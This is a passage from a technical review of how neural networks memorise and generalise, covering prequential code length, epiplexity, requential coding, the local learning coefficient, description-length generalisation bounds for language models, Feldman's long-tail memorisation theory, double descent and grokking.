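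Retraining on blocks produces intermediate networks that also memorise their labels, which makes them overconfident about the next block. If coding with them also takes 5 bits per label, L_preq and the regret both rise to about 250,000 bits, although the labels contain only 166,000 bits. The excess description length returns to about zero. Letting the code switch to uniform guessing whenever the network does worse would bring the regret back to about *n* log₂ *K*.

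On ordinary data, regret includes both general knowledge and memorised detail, so a large value doesn't show which of the two a network has learned. Subtracting the excess description length removes the general part and leaves *n* times the generalisation gap. This remainder uses the final network's loss on new items as its baseline, so it is too large if overfitting has raised that loss. In the example, the remainder is 250,000 bits in both versions. Counterfactual memorisation has the same problem when its baseline model overfits.

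Blier and Ollivier also trained networks on random labels with the variational code. The total description length settled at that of uniform guessing, and the weights held no information about the labels. They conclude, correctly, that networks can't compress such labels. They also conclude that networks trained in the usual way to fit them hold no information in their parameters, but this doesn't follow. A network that can reproduce 166,000 random bits must have stored them somewhere. It fails to compress them because storing them takes as many bits as it saves. Variational training minimises the total description length, so it gains nothing by storing the labels, whereas ordinary training minimises only the loss, which storing them reduces.

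Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights for a receiver who knows the inputs and the training procedure but not the labels. This length excludes any bits that describe random choices made during training. The proof assumes that the network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could infer from its weights and the inputs. This assumption can fail under strong memorisation, when the weights identify the labels almost uniquely and the inferred probability approaches 1. But the failure weakens the bound by at most L_train bits, which is close to zero for a network that has memorised all its labels. Yang and colleagues also use the result to derive a guarantee about errors on new data.

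### Epiplexity

Regret and excess description length describe one training run. Epiplexity is the measure that Finzi and colleagues use for the structure in a source of data at a given computing budget. Consider all programs that can calculate probabilities for a dataset *X*, and draw samples, within a time limit *T*. Among them, let *P* be the one that minimises

length of *P* + average of −log₂ *P*(*X*).

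The length of this best program is the epiplexity of the source. The average code length that remains is its time-bounded entropy.

The average is over all the datasets that the source might produce, so storing the details of one dataset does not help. Random labels therefore have almost no epiplexity, just as they have almost no excess description length. A software licence that appears in nearly every sample does add to epiplexity, because any good program for the source would contain its text. Epiplexity is therefore closer to a measure of general knowledge than of memorisation, although that knowledge can include verbatim text.

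Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Their simple estimate of a network's description length is the area under its loss curve above the final loss. If a network trains on a billion tokens and its loss averages 0.5 bits per token above the final value, the estimate is 500 million bits, or 62.5 megabytes. For a run that sees each item once, this estimate is the regret. Such a run usually has a small generalisation gap, so its excess description length would be about equal to the estimate.

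Using the loss curve from an existing run requires no extra computation. A proper estimate of epiplexity also requires training networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, to find the shortest total code length within the compute budget. Finzi and colleagues still don't consider the estimate rigorous, because it is the difference between two upper bounds on code length, and a program of the estimated length isn't guaranteed to run within the time limit.

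Their more rigorous method, requential coding, produces an actual code for a network. A teacher network trains on the real data, and a student network trains only on text the teacher generates. At each step, the teacher generates a batch of text, and the sender transmits it to a receiver who has an identical copy of the student. Both copies then train on that batch. Because any sample from the teacher will do, a special coding technique can transmit one using little more than the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, measured in bits. If the two networks make nearly the same predictions, the batch takes very few bits, however unpredictable its wording. The total number of bits across all batches gives a code length for the final student.

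*Requential Coding* (2026) estimates that measuring this length takes about 2.33 times the arithmetic and twice the memory of ordinary training. In practice, Finzi and colleagues found it 2 to 10 times slower than computing the simple estimate, because the teacher has to generate text throughout. The simple estimate was typically several times larger than the length measured this way. Finzi and colleagues found that the two methods mostly ranked datasets in the same order, but warn that this may not always happen.

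Researchers used requential coding to compare web text, chess games and small images, with networks of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the most epiplexity, or structural information, and the images had the least. More than 99% of the information in the images counted as random. In all three datasets, structural information was a tiny fraction of the total.

A figure for epiplexity needs a stated computing budget, because the result can change with the budget. In one experiment, networks learned to predict patterns produced by repeatedly applying a simple rule to a row of black and white cells. Epiplexity rose as the budget grew and the networks learned more regularities in the patterns. It dropped abruptly when the budget became large enough for a network to apply the rule step by step, which takes only a short program.

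### How precisely the weights must be specified

Prequential methods need a record of the training run or the means to repeat it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the finished weights and a sample of data. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

Their measure depends on how far the weights can move before the loss rises by more than a small amount *ε*. If a large region of settings is acceptable, a rough description of the weights will do. If only a tiny region is acceptable, the description has to be precise. For small *ε*, the volume of the acceptable region shrinks roughly as

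volume ≈ *c* × *ε*^λ,

where *c* is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. Specifying a point in the region then takes about λ × log₂(1/*ε*) bits, so each halving of *ε* adds λ bits.

Urdshals and colleagues illustrate this with models that have two parameters. If the loss rises in every direction, like the sides of a bowl, λ is 1. If one parameter has no effect, the acceptable region is a long valley and λ is 1/2. A more complicated shape has a λ of 1/4. At an *ε* of 1/1,024, describing these models takes 10, 5 and 2.5 bits respectively, leaving out constants. In classical statistical models, λ is always half the number of parameters. In neural networks it can be much lower, which is another reason file size overstates their complexity.

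The paper proves that a two-part code for *n* data items exists whose length exceeds the ideal by about λ log *n*, where the ideal is the code length under the true distribution. The theorem assumes that some setting of the network matches that distribution exactly. The paper also argues, less formally, that the number of bits needed per weight should grow in proportion to λ.

To test this, Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to fewer and fewer values, until the loss had risen by 0.5. They compared the number of values needed at that point with their estimate of λ at different stages of training. Both increased during training, so the networks became harder to compress. For much of training, the relationship was close to linear, with λ accounting for at least 98% of the variation. The theory predicts a linear relationship between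 λ and the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the paper describes the fit sometimes in terms of bits and sometimes in terms of values. The two relationships can be hard to tell apart over a limited range.

Estimating λ means taking many small, partly random steps around the trained weights and averaging how much the loss rises. Each step requires a gradient calculation, as a training step does, but the network doesn't have to be retrained. The estimates are sensitive to settings such as the size of the region explored. The true λ of a large transformer is unknown, so the agreement with rounding is one of the few checks available. This agreement is better support for using the estimates to compare stages of training than for reading them as absolute numbers of bits.

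Like regret, λ doesn't separate memorised detail from general knowledge. The rounding test can also miss memorised passages, because it tracks the average loss. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.5 adds about 0.72 bits per token. If the loss on a 50-token passage that takes 10 bits to encode rises by the same amount, the passage then takes 46 bits, and the chance of producing it in one random sample falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in 70 trillion. Rounding could make a passage practically impossible to extract while the network still counts as intact. To find out how precisely the weights must be specified to preserve memorised passages, one would have to set the tolerance on the loss of those passages.

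## What a short description guarantees about new data

A short description of a network limits how far its loss on new data can exceed its loss on the training data. Only a few networks have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large training set by luck.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose the loss on each item lies between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose also that the *n* training items are drawn independently from the same source as new items.

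For a network chosen before anyone saw the data, the training loss is an ordinary sample average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it is at least *t* below the expected loss on new data is at most exp(−2*nt*²). The bound for a trained network must allow for a larger gap, because training selected the network for its low loss on these same items.

The solution is to divide a total failure probability δ among all possible networks. A network with a description of *L* bits gets the share δ × 2⁻ᴸ. If a receiver can decode the descriptions without separators, the values 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. Setting exp(−2*nt*²) equal to a network's share and solving for *t* gives its margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network then satisfies

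loss on new data ≤ training loss + √((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

The bound holds for all networks at once, so it holds for the one that training produced. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof in full. The table shows the margin for a million training items and δ = 0.05.

| Description of the network | Margin |
|---|---|
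| 0 bits (chosen before seeing the data) | 0.0012 |
| 7,200 bits | 0.05 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.19 |
| 124 million raw weights of 16 bits each | 26 |

The loss can't exceed 1, so a bound with a margin of 26 is useless, or "vacuous" as researchers call it. With a million items, the margin is 1 when the description is about 2.9 million bits long. Halving the margin requires a description a quarter as long or four times as much data.

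The first row also describes a test on a million held-out items, since the network is fixed before anyone looks at them. Held-out data is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to know how well a network performs, because it gives a far tighter answer. The bound is of interest because, if it is tight, it explains why the network does well on new data by showing that the network fits the training data and is simple.

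The designer must fix the code before seeing the training data, but can base it on anything else, including a network trained on other data. Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same, and described only the changes to its weights. This gave an upper bound of 35% on the error rate. Starting from random weights gave a bound of 72%, which is above the 50% error rate of guessing.

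A tuned prompt takes even fewer bits to describe. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 take 150 bits, which gives a margin of 0.23 with 1,000 examples and 0.73 with 100. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses such small samples by using better-informed priors, which is equivalent to giving more likely prompts shorter codes.

### Documents as data points

Applying the bound to a language model raises three problems. The loss has no upper limit, because a token's code length grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. The tokens in a document are not independent of one another. Describing the weights also takes far too many bits for the bound to be useful.

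Lotfi and colleagues bounded the loss by mixing the network's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. If that share is 10% and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, every token gets a probability of at least one in 500,000 and a code length of at most 19 bits. The margin is then multiplied by the range of possible losses, which is also almost 19 bits. To get independent items, they treated each document as one item, with its average loss per token as the item's loss.

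To shorten the description, they let training change the weights only through 5,000 to 200,000 numbers, much as in the two-part code with random directions. They rounded each number to one of 11 or 17 values and compressed the result with arithmetic coding. The table gives the results for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, in bits per token.

| Network | Bound | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
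| Compressed during training | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The compressed network was the first language model proven to do better than guessing on new documents. But it is a very poor one. Its samples are strings of common words and punctuation with no grammar, whereas the ordinary network wrote readable sentences about sport.

Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger networks get better bounds, and conclude that larger models are not simply better at regurgitating their training data, but the evidence for this is thin. Four networks with 354 to 849 million parameters had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10, barely below the smallest network's 12.12. When the loss measured whether the right token was among the network's top 100 guesses, the smallest network had the best bound. These networks were so compressed that they could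 regurgitate very little, so they are poor evidence about ordinary networks.

### Tokens as data points

A collection contains far more tokens than documents, so counting tokens instead of documents makes *n* much larger and permits longer descriptions. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, using Azuma's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but allows each item to depend on the ones before it. They no longer needed to restrict training, because it was enough to round the weights of finished, publicly available models, and these models write normal text.

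| Model | Tokens in the dataset | Bound (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 9 billion | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, 2 bits per weight | 1.2 trillion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2 13B, 2 bits per weight | 1.2 trillion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2 70B, 2 bits per weight | 1.2 trillion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Of the three Llama models, the largest has the lowest training loss but the worst bound, because its description is ten times as long as the smallest model's. A rough calculation with 2 bits per weight and a loss range of 18 bits gives a margin of about 1.1 bits per token for the 7B model and 3.6 for the 70B model.

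These figures are much better than the earlier ones, but they guarantee less. The document bound applies to new documents, while the token bound applies only to contexts already in the dataset, and limits how badly the model would predict the next token if the source produced that token again. If a letter in the dataset contains "The patient went home on Tuesday", the token bound covers the other words that might have followed "went home on" in that letter, but not letters about other patients.

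Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens could often come next, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't succeed just by repeating the tokens it was trained on. They also estimated the quantity that the bound limits, using GPT-2 models of different sizes, and found a correlation of 0.979 with accuracy on other language tasks. The first point is sound, but the correlation is weak support because it rests on only four models, and almost anything that improves with size would correlate with accuracy across them.

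The reply also fails for text that has only one possible continuation. In the middle of a widely copied licence, for example, generating the next token afresh gives the same token, so a model that recites the licence gets a perfect score.

Another of their experiments suggests that compression removes memorised detail first. They trained GPT-2 models on number sequences that followed short formulas, and other models on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences much sooner than the regular ones. A bound for a heavily rounded model may therefore apply to a model that has memorised less than the original.

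### How the bounds change with size

Developers usually train larger models on more data, so it is more relevant to compare models whose datasets grow with their size. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied Pythia models at the point in training when they had processed about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a given computing budget. They also improved the bound. Using a hundredth of the bits per token cuts the margin to a tenth in the basic version, whereas it cuts the largest term to a hundredth in theirs.

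In their example of a typical model, the description takes 3 bits per parameter, or 0.15 bits per training token. The bound adds a margin of about 2.6 bits per token to a training loss of about 2.9. The total is well below the 15.6 bits that uniform guessing would take, so the bound is informative, although the margin is nearly as large as the loss.

The bound improved as the models grew, but most of the margin stayed the same. With 4 bits and 20 training tokens per parameter, the description length per token is the same at every model size, and so are the two largest terms in the margin. The training loss fell, and so did two smaller parts of the margin, the error from rounding and a term for how much the loss varies between tokens.

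The margin would shrink further if larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues' evidence that they do is the regret of a prequential code, which grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. For the Pythia models, the regret was still more bits than the rounded weights, and it would become fewer only at 20 to 30 billion parameters. Nobody can rebuild a network from its regret alone, so a bound based on it is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

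*Requential Coding* removes this objection by using the length of an actual code for the network. The paper compares its bounds with those from an idealised rounding to 4 bits that costs no accuracy. With 20 tokens per parameter, the requential bounds were lower and improved with size. Leaving out the smallest networks, the number of bits per parameter fell steadily as the networks grew. For a network with 247 million parameters that read text one character at a time, the margin was about 0.38 bits per character. (Figures per character are not comparable with figures per token, since a token usually covers several characters.)

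If the trend continues, the margin will approach zero for very large networks, though this extrapolates from networks with at most about a billion parameters. The guarantee applies to the student network that the code describes, whereas a developer would normally release a network trained directly on the real data. And it still covers only contexts in the training data.

Under the same code, repeated training on a set of 100 million tokens gave the lowest bound after about one pass. Further passes kept lowering the training loss, but they lengthened the description enough to outweigh the gain. The description can only grow, so it still includes details that the network has since forgotten. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends informative bounds to training in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check.

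### Does regret predict the generalisation gap?

Yang and colleagues bound test errors in terms of regret. Their setting has *m* + *n* labelled examples, with *m* chosen at random for training and the other *n* used as the test set. The theorem requires weights of finite precision and a network that nearly fits its training labels. It uses their result that the average regret is at least the description length of the weights, so regret can replace *L*.

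But that description is for a receiver who knows which inputs the network trained on. The full description must also specify how the examples were divided, which makes the bound vacuous. For example, four examples can be divided into two for training and two for testing in six ways. If a set of answers is wrong on exactly two of the four, the chance that both errors are in the test set is one in six. The bound can exclude only outcomes whose chance is below a certain threshold, and the extra length needed to specify the division lowers that threshold below one in six. The bound therefore can't exclude a network that gets every training example right and every test example wrong.

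The same calculation works for any number of examples and any regret, even zero. The theorem is true, but it never rules out a test error of 100%. A second version, for training procedures that involve chance, has the same defect.

The case for regret therefore rests on the experiments. On CIFAR-10, regret per item had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether the gap was measured in accuracy or in loss. The reported correlations on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, were at least 0.9. The best of the rival measures, which estimate mutual information, reached 0.84 for the gap in loss on CIFAR-10.

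Part of this correlation is built in, because regret per item is the sum of the gap in loss and the excess description length per item. Even if the excess were noise unrelated to the gap, with a standard deviation 43% as large as the gap's, the correlation would be 0.92. The rival measures do not contain the gap, so the comparison favours regret. Regret does not contain the gap in accuracy, but that gap tends to rise and fall with the gap in loss.

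Regret also depends on unseen data, because each block of training data is new to the network that encodes it. The prequential code length therefore measures performance on new items. The correlation mainly shows that networks that did badly on new blocks during training also did badly on the test set. A harder test would check whether regret predicts the gap better than the loss on the last block alone, measured just before the network trains on it. Yang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

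The number of networks also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 540 runs on CIFAR-10 are 27 combinations of settings with 20 repeats each, and the correlations include only runs with a training accuracy above 85%. The 99 runs on CIFAR-100 are 33 combinations with three repeats each. Three of those runs had a negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on a description length. These networks had hardly learned their training data, with an accuracy below 25%. All the networks were image classifiers, and Yang and colleagues leave language models to future work.

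### Poor guarantees and good performance

A long description weakens the guarantee without making the network worse, because the guarantee is only an upper limit on the true loss. The ordinary GPT-2 had a useless bound of 70.76 bits per token, but its loss on held-out text was only 4.35 bits per token, far lower than that of the compressed network with the better bound.

A network's description may be long because the code is inefficient, or because the network has stored details that are irrelevant to new data. Urdshals and colleagues point out that networks can reach the same loss while storing different amounts of information. If a network memorises a million random six-digit reference numbers, its description grows by about 20 million bits, but it may predict the other text in a new document as well as before. For some tasks, storing such details is necessary for high accuracy.

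### Good guarantees and verbatim recall

A short description doesn't rule out verbatim recall either. In the example with a million items and a 100,000-bit description, suppose the network also memorises a private 50-token passage that takes 150 bits. The description grows to 100,150 bits, and the margin rises only from 0.1862 to 0.1863, although the network can now reproduce the passage word for word.

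In total, a network can't hold more bits about its training data than it takes to describe the network. A network with a 100,000-bit description can therefore hold at most about 670 passages of 150 bits each. For a useful language model, this limit is too loose to be reassuring. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 billion bits to describe, enough for about 93 million such passages.

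A further difficulty with the rounded models is that the guarantee applies only to the network after rounding, which may have lost passages that the original network can still reproduce.

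## When accurate learning requires memorisation

Description-length bounds give the best guarantees to networks that store little about particular training items, but accurate learning sometimes requires memorisation, as Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Image classifiers often label 95–100% of their training images correctly and only 50–80% of new ones, so they must have memorised many training labels, including wrong ones. Feldman argues that on many kinds of data a learner can't reach the best possible accuracy without this memorisation.

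### Rare cases that appear once

Most classes contain a few common subtypes and many rare ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, show different species from different angles and in different surroundings. Statisticians call such a distribution long-tailed.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs in ten classes, and 1,000 of them are the only examples of their subtypes. Suppose also that a learner can't work out a subtype's class from the other photographs. If it ignores the single example, it has to guess the class, and it is right one time in ten. If 500 of these subtypes each make up one in 10,000 of all photographs, together they account for 5% of new photographs, so ignoring their examples adds 4.5 percentage points to the error rate. If the other 500 each make up one in 10 million, ignoring their examples adds only 0.0045 points.

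Each subtype appears only once in the training data, so the learner can't determine how common it is. The learner therefore has to memorise all 1,000 labels or lose accuracy, even though the half outside the first group are almost useless.

Feldman proves a general version. If a learner gets *k* of the once-seen training items wrong, its expected error on new data exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ₁ × *k*, where

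τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here *n* is the number of training items and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subtype. The ratio is the average frequency of a subtype that appeared exactly once. In the example, τ₁ is about 1/20,000 and guessing gets 900 labels wrong, which again gives 4.5 points.

In a more realistic example, Feldman assumes 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. In a training set of 50,000 items, about 17% are the only examples of their subtype. With ten classes, the optimal error rate is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 points higher. This difference almost disappears if no subtypes have frequencies near 1/*n*, because then nearly every subtype is either common enough to appear many times or too rare to matter.

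The argument also applies to wrong labels. If labels are usually right, the label on the only example of a subtype is the best evidence available, so the learner should memorise it even though it may be wrong. When a subtype has many examples, the others can show that a label is wrong, and memorising it can reduce accuracy.

### Removing the memorised images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this theory on image classifiers. They gave each training image a memorisation score equal to its counterfactual memorisation, measured by the share of networks that classify it correctly. To score every image at once, they trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of each dataset.

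On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of random images. The memorised images were more useful than average, but this doesn't show that memorising them helped, because unusual images may also teach a network more about general features.

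The theory more specifically predicts that a memorised image mainly helps with new images of the same subtype. Feldman and Zhang therefore looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. In each pair, the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
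|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

MNIST has few pairs because its handwritten digits vary little and each digit has thousands of examples.

They then retrained a CIFAR-100 network 100 times on all the training images and 100 times without the ones in the pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Removing the training images therefore lowered accuracy almost only on the test images they resembled, which is strong evidence for the theory.

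Some of the benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. Memorising such images would help less with new photographs. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller than 40 points, and most of the image pairs behind them looked alike without coming from the same series.

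The experiment also doesn't show that all the memorisation was useful. By the 0.25 threshold, the CIFAR-100 networks had memorised 18,099 training images, but at most 1,015 of these had a large effect on any test image. The theory predicts some waste, since a learner can't tell in advance which single examples will matter, but it is unclear how much was necessary to memorise.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts its results as support for the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of their features.

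If the theory is right, limiting memorisation should reduce accuracy most on rare groups. Feldman and Zhang expect both compressing a network and training it with methods that protect privacy to have this effect.

### Why the weights keep irrelevant details

A label from ten classes carries only 3.3 bits, so the need to memorise labels doesn't explain why a network would store most of an image or a passage. Brown and colleagues prove that some tasks require even this. In one of their tasks, meant as a simple model of language modelling, they construct the data as follows:

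1. Each subtype has a reference string of *d* random bits.
2. A training example consists of the subtype's number and a copy of the beginning of its string. The copy stops at a random point, and each bit has a fixed chance of being wrong.
3. The learner then gets the beginning of another faulty copy and has to predict the next bit.
4. There are as many subtypes as training examples, so about 37% of the subtypes appear exactly once.

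Suppose the reference strings have 1,000 bits and a tenth of the copied bits are wrong. For a subtype that appeared once, the learner has a single copy of about 500 bits. A question may concern any position, and the best answer is the bit in the copy, which matches the reference string 90% of the time. If the weights don't hold that bit, the learner can only guess. It therefore has to keep all of the roughly 500 bits, including about 50 wrong ones, because it can't tell from a single copy which bits are wrong.

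The errors are irrelevant to future questions, but an observer who knows the reference string can locate them by comparing it with the copy stored in the weights. With an error rate of 10%, the locations of the errors amount to 0.469 bits of information per position, or about 235 bits for the whole copy. Brown and colleagues prove that as a learner's error approaches the lowest achievable, its model must hold almost all of this irrelevant information about the examples that appeared once. The total grows in proportion to *nd*, the number of examples times their length. The result applies to every learning algorithm.

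In their second task, the binary strings in each cluster share values at a few positions and have random values everywhere else. The learner must assign a new string to the right cluster. A single example doesn't show which positions are fixed, so the learner has to compare the new string with most of the stored example. Its model must again hold a number of bits proportional to *nd*, nearly all of them about random positions.

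These theorems concern how much information the weights hold, and don't show that anyone can extract it. Brown and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers and neural networks on data from the second task, then tried to reconstruct training examples using only the models' outputs. On average, the attacks recovered more than 97% of the bits of the examples that were alone in their cluster.

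A language model faces a similar problem with a phone number that appears on one web page, because nothing on the page shows whether the number will turn up again elsewhere. The analogy is limited because the proofs assume that the subtypes are independent of one another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. In real text, other documents help to predict a rare one, so the model has less to store. According to the 2025 survey, it is also unclear how far the results carry over to typical datasets.

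### How more data reduces the requirement

A learner that sees several examples of each cluster can begin to separate what the examples have in common from what is accidental. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculate how quickly the required memorisation falls as the number of examples grows. Their learner sees *n* examples from one cluster, each with *d* coordinates, and has to tell new members of the cluster from other points. The table gives the number of bits about the examples that any accurate learner must memorise, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

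| Type of cluster | Bits required | With *d* = 10,000 and *n* = 1 | With *d* = 10,000 and *n* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points spread around a centre in a bell curve | *d*/*n* | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Binary strings with a few fixed positions | *d*/4ⁿ | 2,500 | 10 |

The requirement falls much faster for the second type because a position where two examples differ must be irrelevant, so the learner can discard it. In the first type, every coordinate carries a little information about the centre, so the learner can't discard any of them. Simple learning methods come close to both figures, at least while *n* is small compared with *d*.

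The proof uses the weak correlation between two members of a cluster. In a typical case of the first type with 10,000 coordinates, two members have a correlation of 0.01 at each coordinate. By a strong data processing inequality, a result from information theory, each bit the model stores about its single training example gives at most 0.01², or 0.0001, bits about a new member. Recognising new members with an error rate of at most one third takes at least a third of a bit, so the model must store about 3,300 bits about the training example. Additional examples show more accurately where the cluster's centre is, so each stored bit gives more information about a new member and the model needs fewer of them.

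When the data contain many clusters, those with the fewest examples contribute most to the total. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that web text with rare words had the most memorised bits. Feldman and colleagues argue that the theory is relevant to language models because these models represent similar contexts as nearby points, which form clusters of very different sizes. But Feldman and colleagues don't measure these clusters, so their formulas can't yet predict how many bits a language model has to memorise.

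### Does memorising harm predictions on new text?

A model's loss on its training data can fall below the entropy of the source, because training fits the model to that data. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, claim to prove that the model's loss on new data must then get worse, which seems to contradict the argument so far. Their proof uses Gibbs' inequality, by which no model's average code length for a source can be lower than the source's entropy. But that average is taken over everything the source might produce, so the inequality doesn't limit the loss on a particular training set.

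In the earlier example, each document ends in a random six-digit reference number. A network could memorise the numbers in its training documents and treat all numbers as equally likely in any other document. Its training loss would be below the entropy, and its predictions for new documents would be as good as possible. Badger and Neligeorge also argue that the code lengths of the training and test data have a fixed minimum sum, so that shortening one must lengthen the other. Their argument leaves out the bits stored in the weights.

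Their experiment is more convincing than the proof. They trained a model with about 75 million parameters for many passes over only 50 million tokens, which normally leads to severe overfitting. They trained the model to bring its loss on each token towards an estimate of that token's entropy, rather than towards zero. This gave a lower and more stable loss on held-out text. The estimates came from another model, so some of the improvement may be due to what that model had learned. Still, the result suggests that a network can memorise far more than is useful when it is trained on a small dataset many times.

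### When the data exceed the network's capacity

Held-out loss sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as a network or its training set grows, a pattern known as double descent. Morris and colleagues located the start of the second fall by measuring both the capacity of their networks and the information content of their data in bits. Held-out loss rose as the information content approached capacity and dropped rapidly once it exceeded capacity.

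The largest network in Morris and colleagues' main capacity experiment could store 25.1 million bits. If a 64-token sequence of web text takes about 250 bits to encode, the network has room for about 100,000 sequences. This is roughly the training set size at which they saw held-out loss begin to fall.

One proposed theory is that a full network can no longer store items individually and has to share information between them, which leads it to generalise. Storing a grammar rule once, for example, takes less space than storing its effects on each of a thousand sentences. The theory is plausible for text, and the link between capacity and generalisation supports it. But a larger training set also contains more evidence about general patterns, so held-out loss might fall even in a network with unlimited space.

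The same curve appeared on random strings, where sharing information can't explain it. New strings contain 11 bits per token whatever the network has learned, so its held-out loss can't fall below that. The loss presumably rises because the network makes overconfident predictions, then falls because its predictions move back towards uniform guessing as it memorises a smaller share of each string.

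A network can generalise before it has used all its capacity to memorise. Image classifiers can fit nearly all their training labels and still do well on new images.

### Grokking as a race

Morris and colleagues call the transition at capacity "grokking", but the word usually describes a delay within a single training run, in which a network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training data long before it does on held-out data. Song and Ye investigated how large a network has to be for this delay to occur.

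Their main task was division modulo a prime number *p*. For example, 3 divided by 5 modulo 7 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of all possible divisions and tested them on the other half, with ten runs for each combination of size and prime. They also measured two times separately:

- The generalisation time is the number of passes through the training data before a network gets 99% of the held-out divisions right.
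- The memorisation time is the number of passes before a network of the same size gets 99% of its training labels right when the labels are random and contain as many bits as those of the division task.

The smallest networks learned neither the training data nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise every training label. Networks consistently memorised first and generalised later only above a certain size. In this task, then, a network can generalise without first filling its capacity, and having spare capacity does not guarantee grokking.

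Song and Ye explain this as a race. Memorisation time depended mainly on *f*, the information in the labels divided by the network's capacity. For values of *f* between 0.018 and 0.513, it roughly followed

memorisation time = 12.068 × exp(11.109 × *f*).

When the labels would fill half the network's capacity, memorising them takes about 3,100 passes. Doubling the network's size reduces this to about 190, but only about halves the time needed to generalise. As networks grow, memorisation therefore becomes faster than generalisation.

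The constants in this law are uncertain. A second fit, to the data that Song and Ye used to predict grokking, gave 2.94 × exp(15.5 × *f*). At half capacity, this predicts about 6,800 passes instead of 3,100. Song and Ye present the exponential form as a description of their measurements and offer only a simplified theoretical motivation for it.

For *p* = 113, the training labels contain about 43,000 bits. By Song and Ye's estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. By their fitted laws, memorising the labels takes longer than learning the rule until the network has roughly 245,000 parameters. Between these two sizes, a network could memorise all the labels but learns the rule first.

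Across ten primes, the network size at which the two measured times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which consistent grokking began, and predicted it better than capacity alone. But grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. Song and Ye found that this offset changed with the training settings, so predictions for new settings need recalibration. Their generalisation time may also include some time spent memorising, since both can happen in the same run.

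The laws also predicted that no network size would consistently grok for primes above about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. None of the tested sizes consistently grokked at 193, 197 or 199. However, Song and Ye found five cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, so the boundary is approximate.

### Rules and exceptions

The two accounts of the transition apply to different conditions. Morris and colleagues compared networks after long training on random strings or web text, and found the transition where the data fill the network's whole capacity. Song and Ye followed networks during training, and their memorisation law applies to data that fill at most about half the capacity. A network can't memorise all of a dataset that exceeds its capacity, however long it trains, but with a smaller dataset it may memorise or generalise first. In Song and Ye's experiments, the order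 depended largely on which was faster. Their networks were trained with weight decay and dropout, which discourage memorisation, so networks trained without them might begin to grok at smaller sizes.

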